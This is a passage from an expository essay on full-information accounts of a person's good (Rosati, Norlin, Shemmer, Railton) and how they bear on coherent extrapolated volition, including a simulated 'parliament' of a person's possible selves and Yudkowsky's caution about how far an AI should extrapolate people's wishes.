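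Connie Rosati, another philosopher, raised a related problem. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of ignoring them each require a different kind of person. Choosing between them is therefore unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because eating licorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

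Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to see how much this hurts them. Her informed self would need that empathy to understand the situation, and might want her to stop. But the woman may not care what such a different person wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

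Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to accounts that require people to know everything about their options, but not to an account that requires a person to know only as much as she is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011) argues for a similar limit on different grounds in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. He holds that a fully informed self could not reasonably want a person to want something unless there were a rational way for her to acquire that desire, which depends on what the informed self could reliably convey to her. These more modest ideals are closer to what a Deliberative Poll or a good course can test, since both try to convey information to actual people.

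crazy88 and the co-author offer a different reply on behalf of coherent extrapolated volition. Railton's account is meant to define a person's good, so it has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. An AI would only need an estimate that was accurate enough to act on. It could simulate many versions of a person, who had developed along different paths, and let them vote and bargain like a parliament. No version would have to live every life, and disagreement between them would be something to settle by voting. The parliament has its own difficulties. None of its members could compare all the possible lives, a careless selection might fill it with people whom their lives had driven mad, and simulations that detailed might themselves deserve moral consideration.

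A commenter on the post, apparently Yudkowsky himself, questions whether living a life always puts a person in the best position to judge it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he does not want an AI to give him some for that reason. On this view, anyone extrapolating a person's values should sometimes use her present values to judge what she might become. They would then need a way to tell which changes in values count as learning, and measuring opinion before and after an event cannot provide one.

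Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the extrapolation should stop there. Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate further, but with more caution the further it goes, and more caution about making things happen than about preventing them. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, he would see a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill their lives with them.
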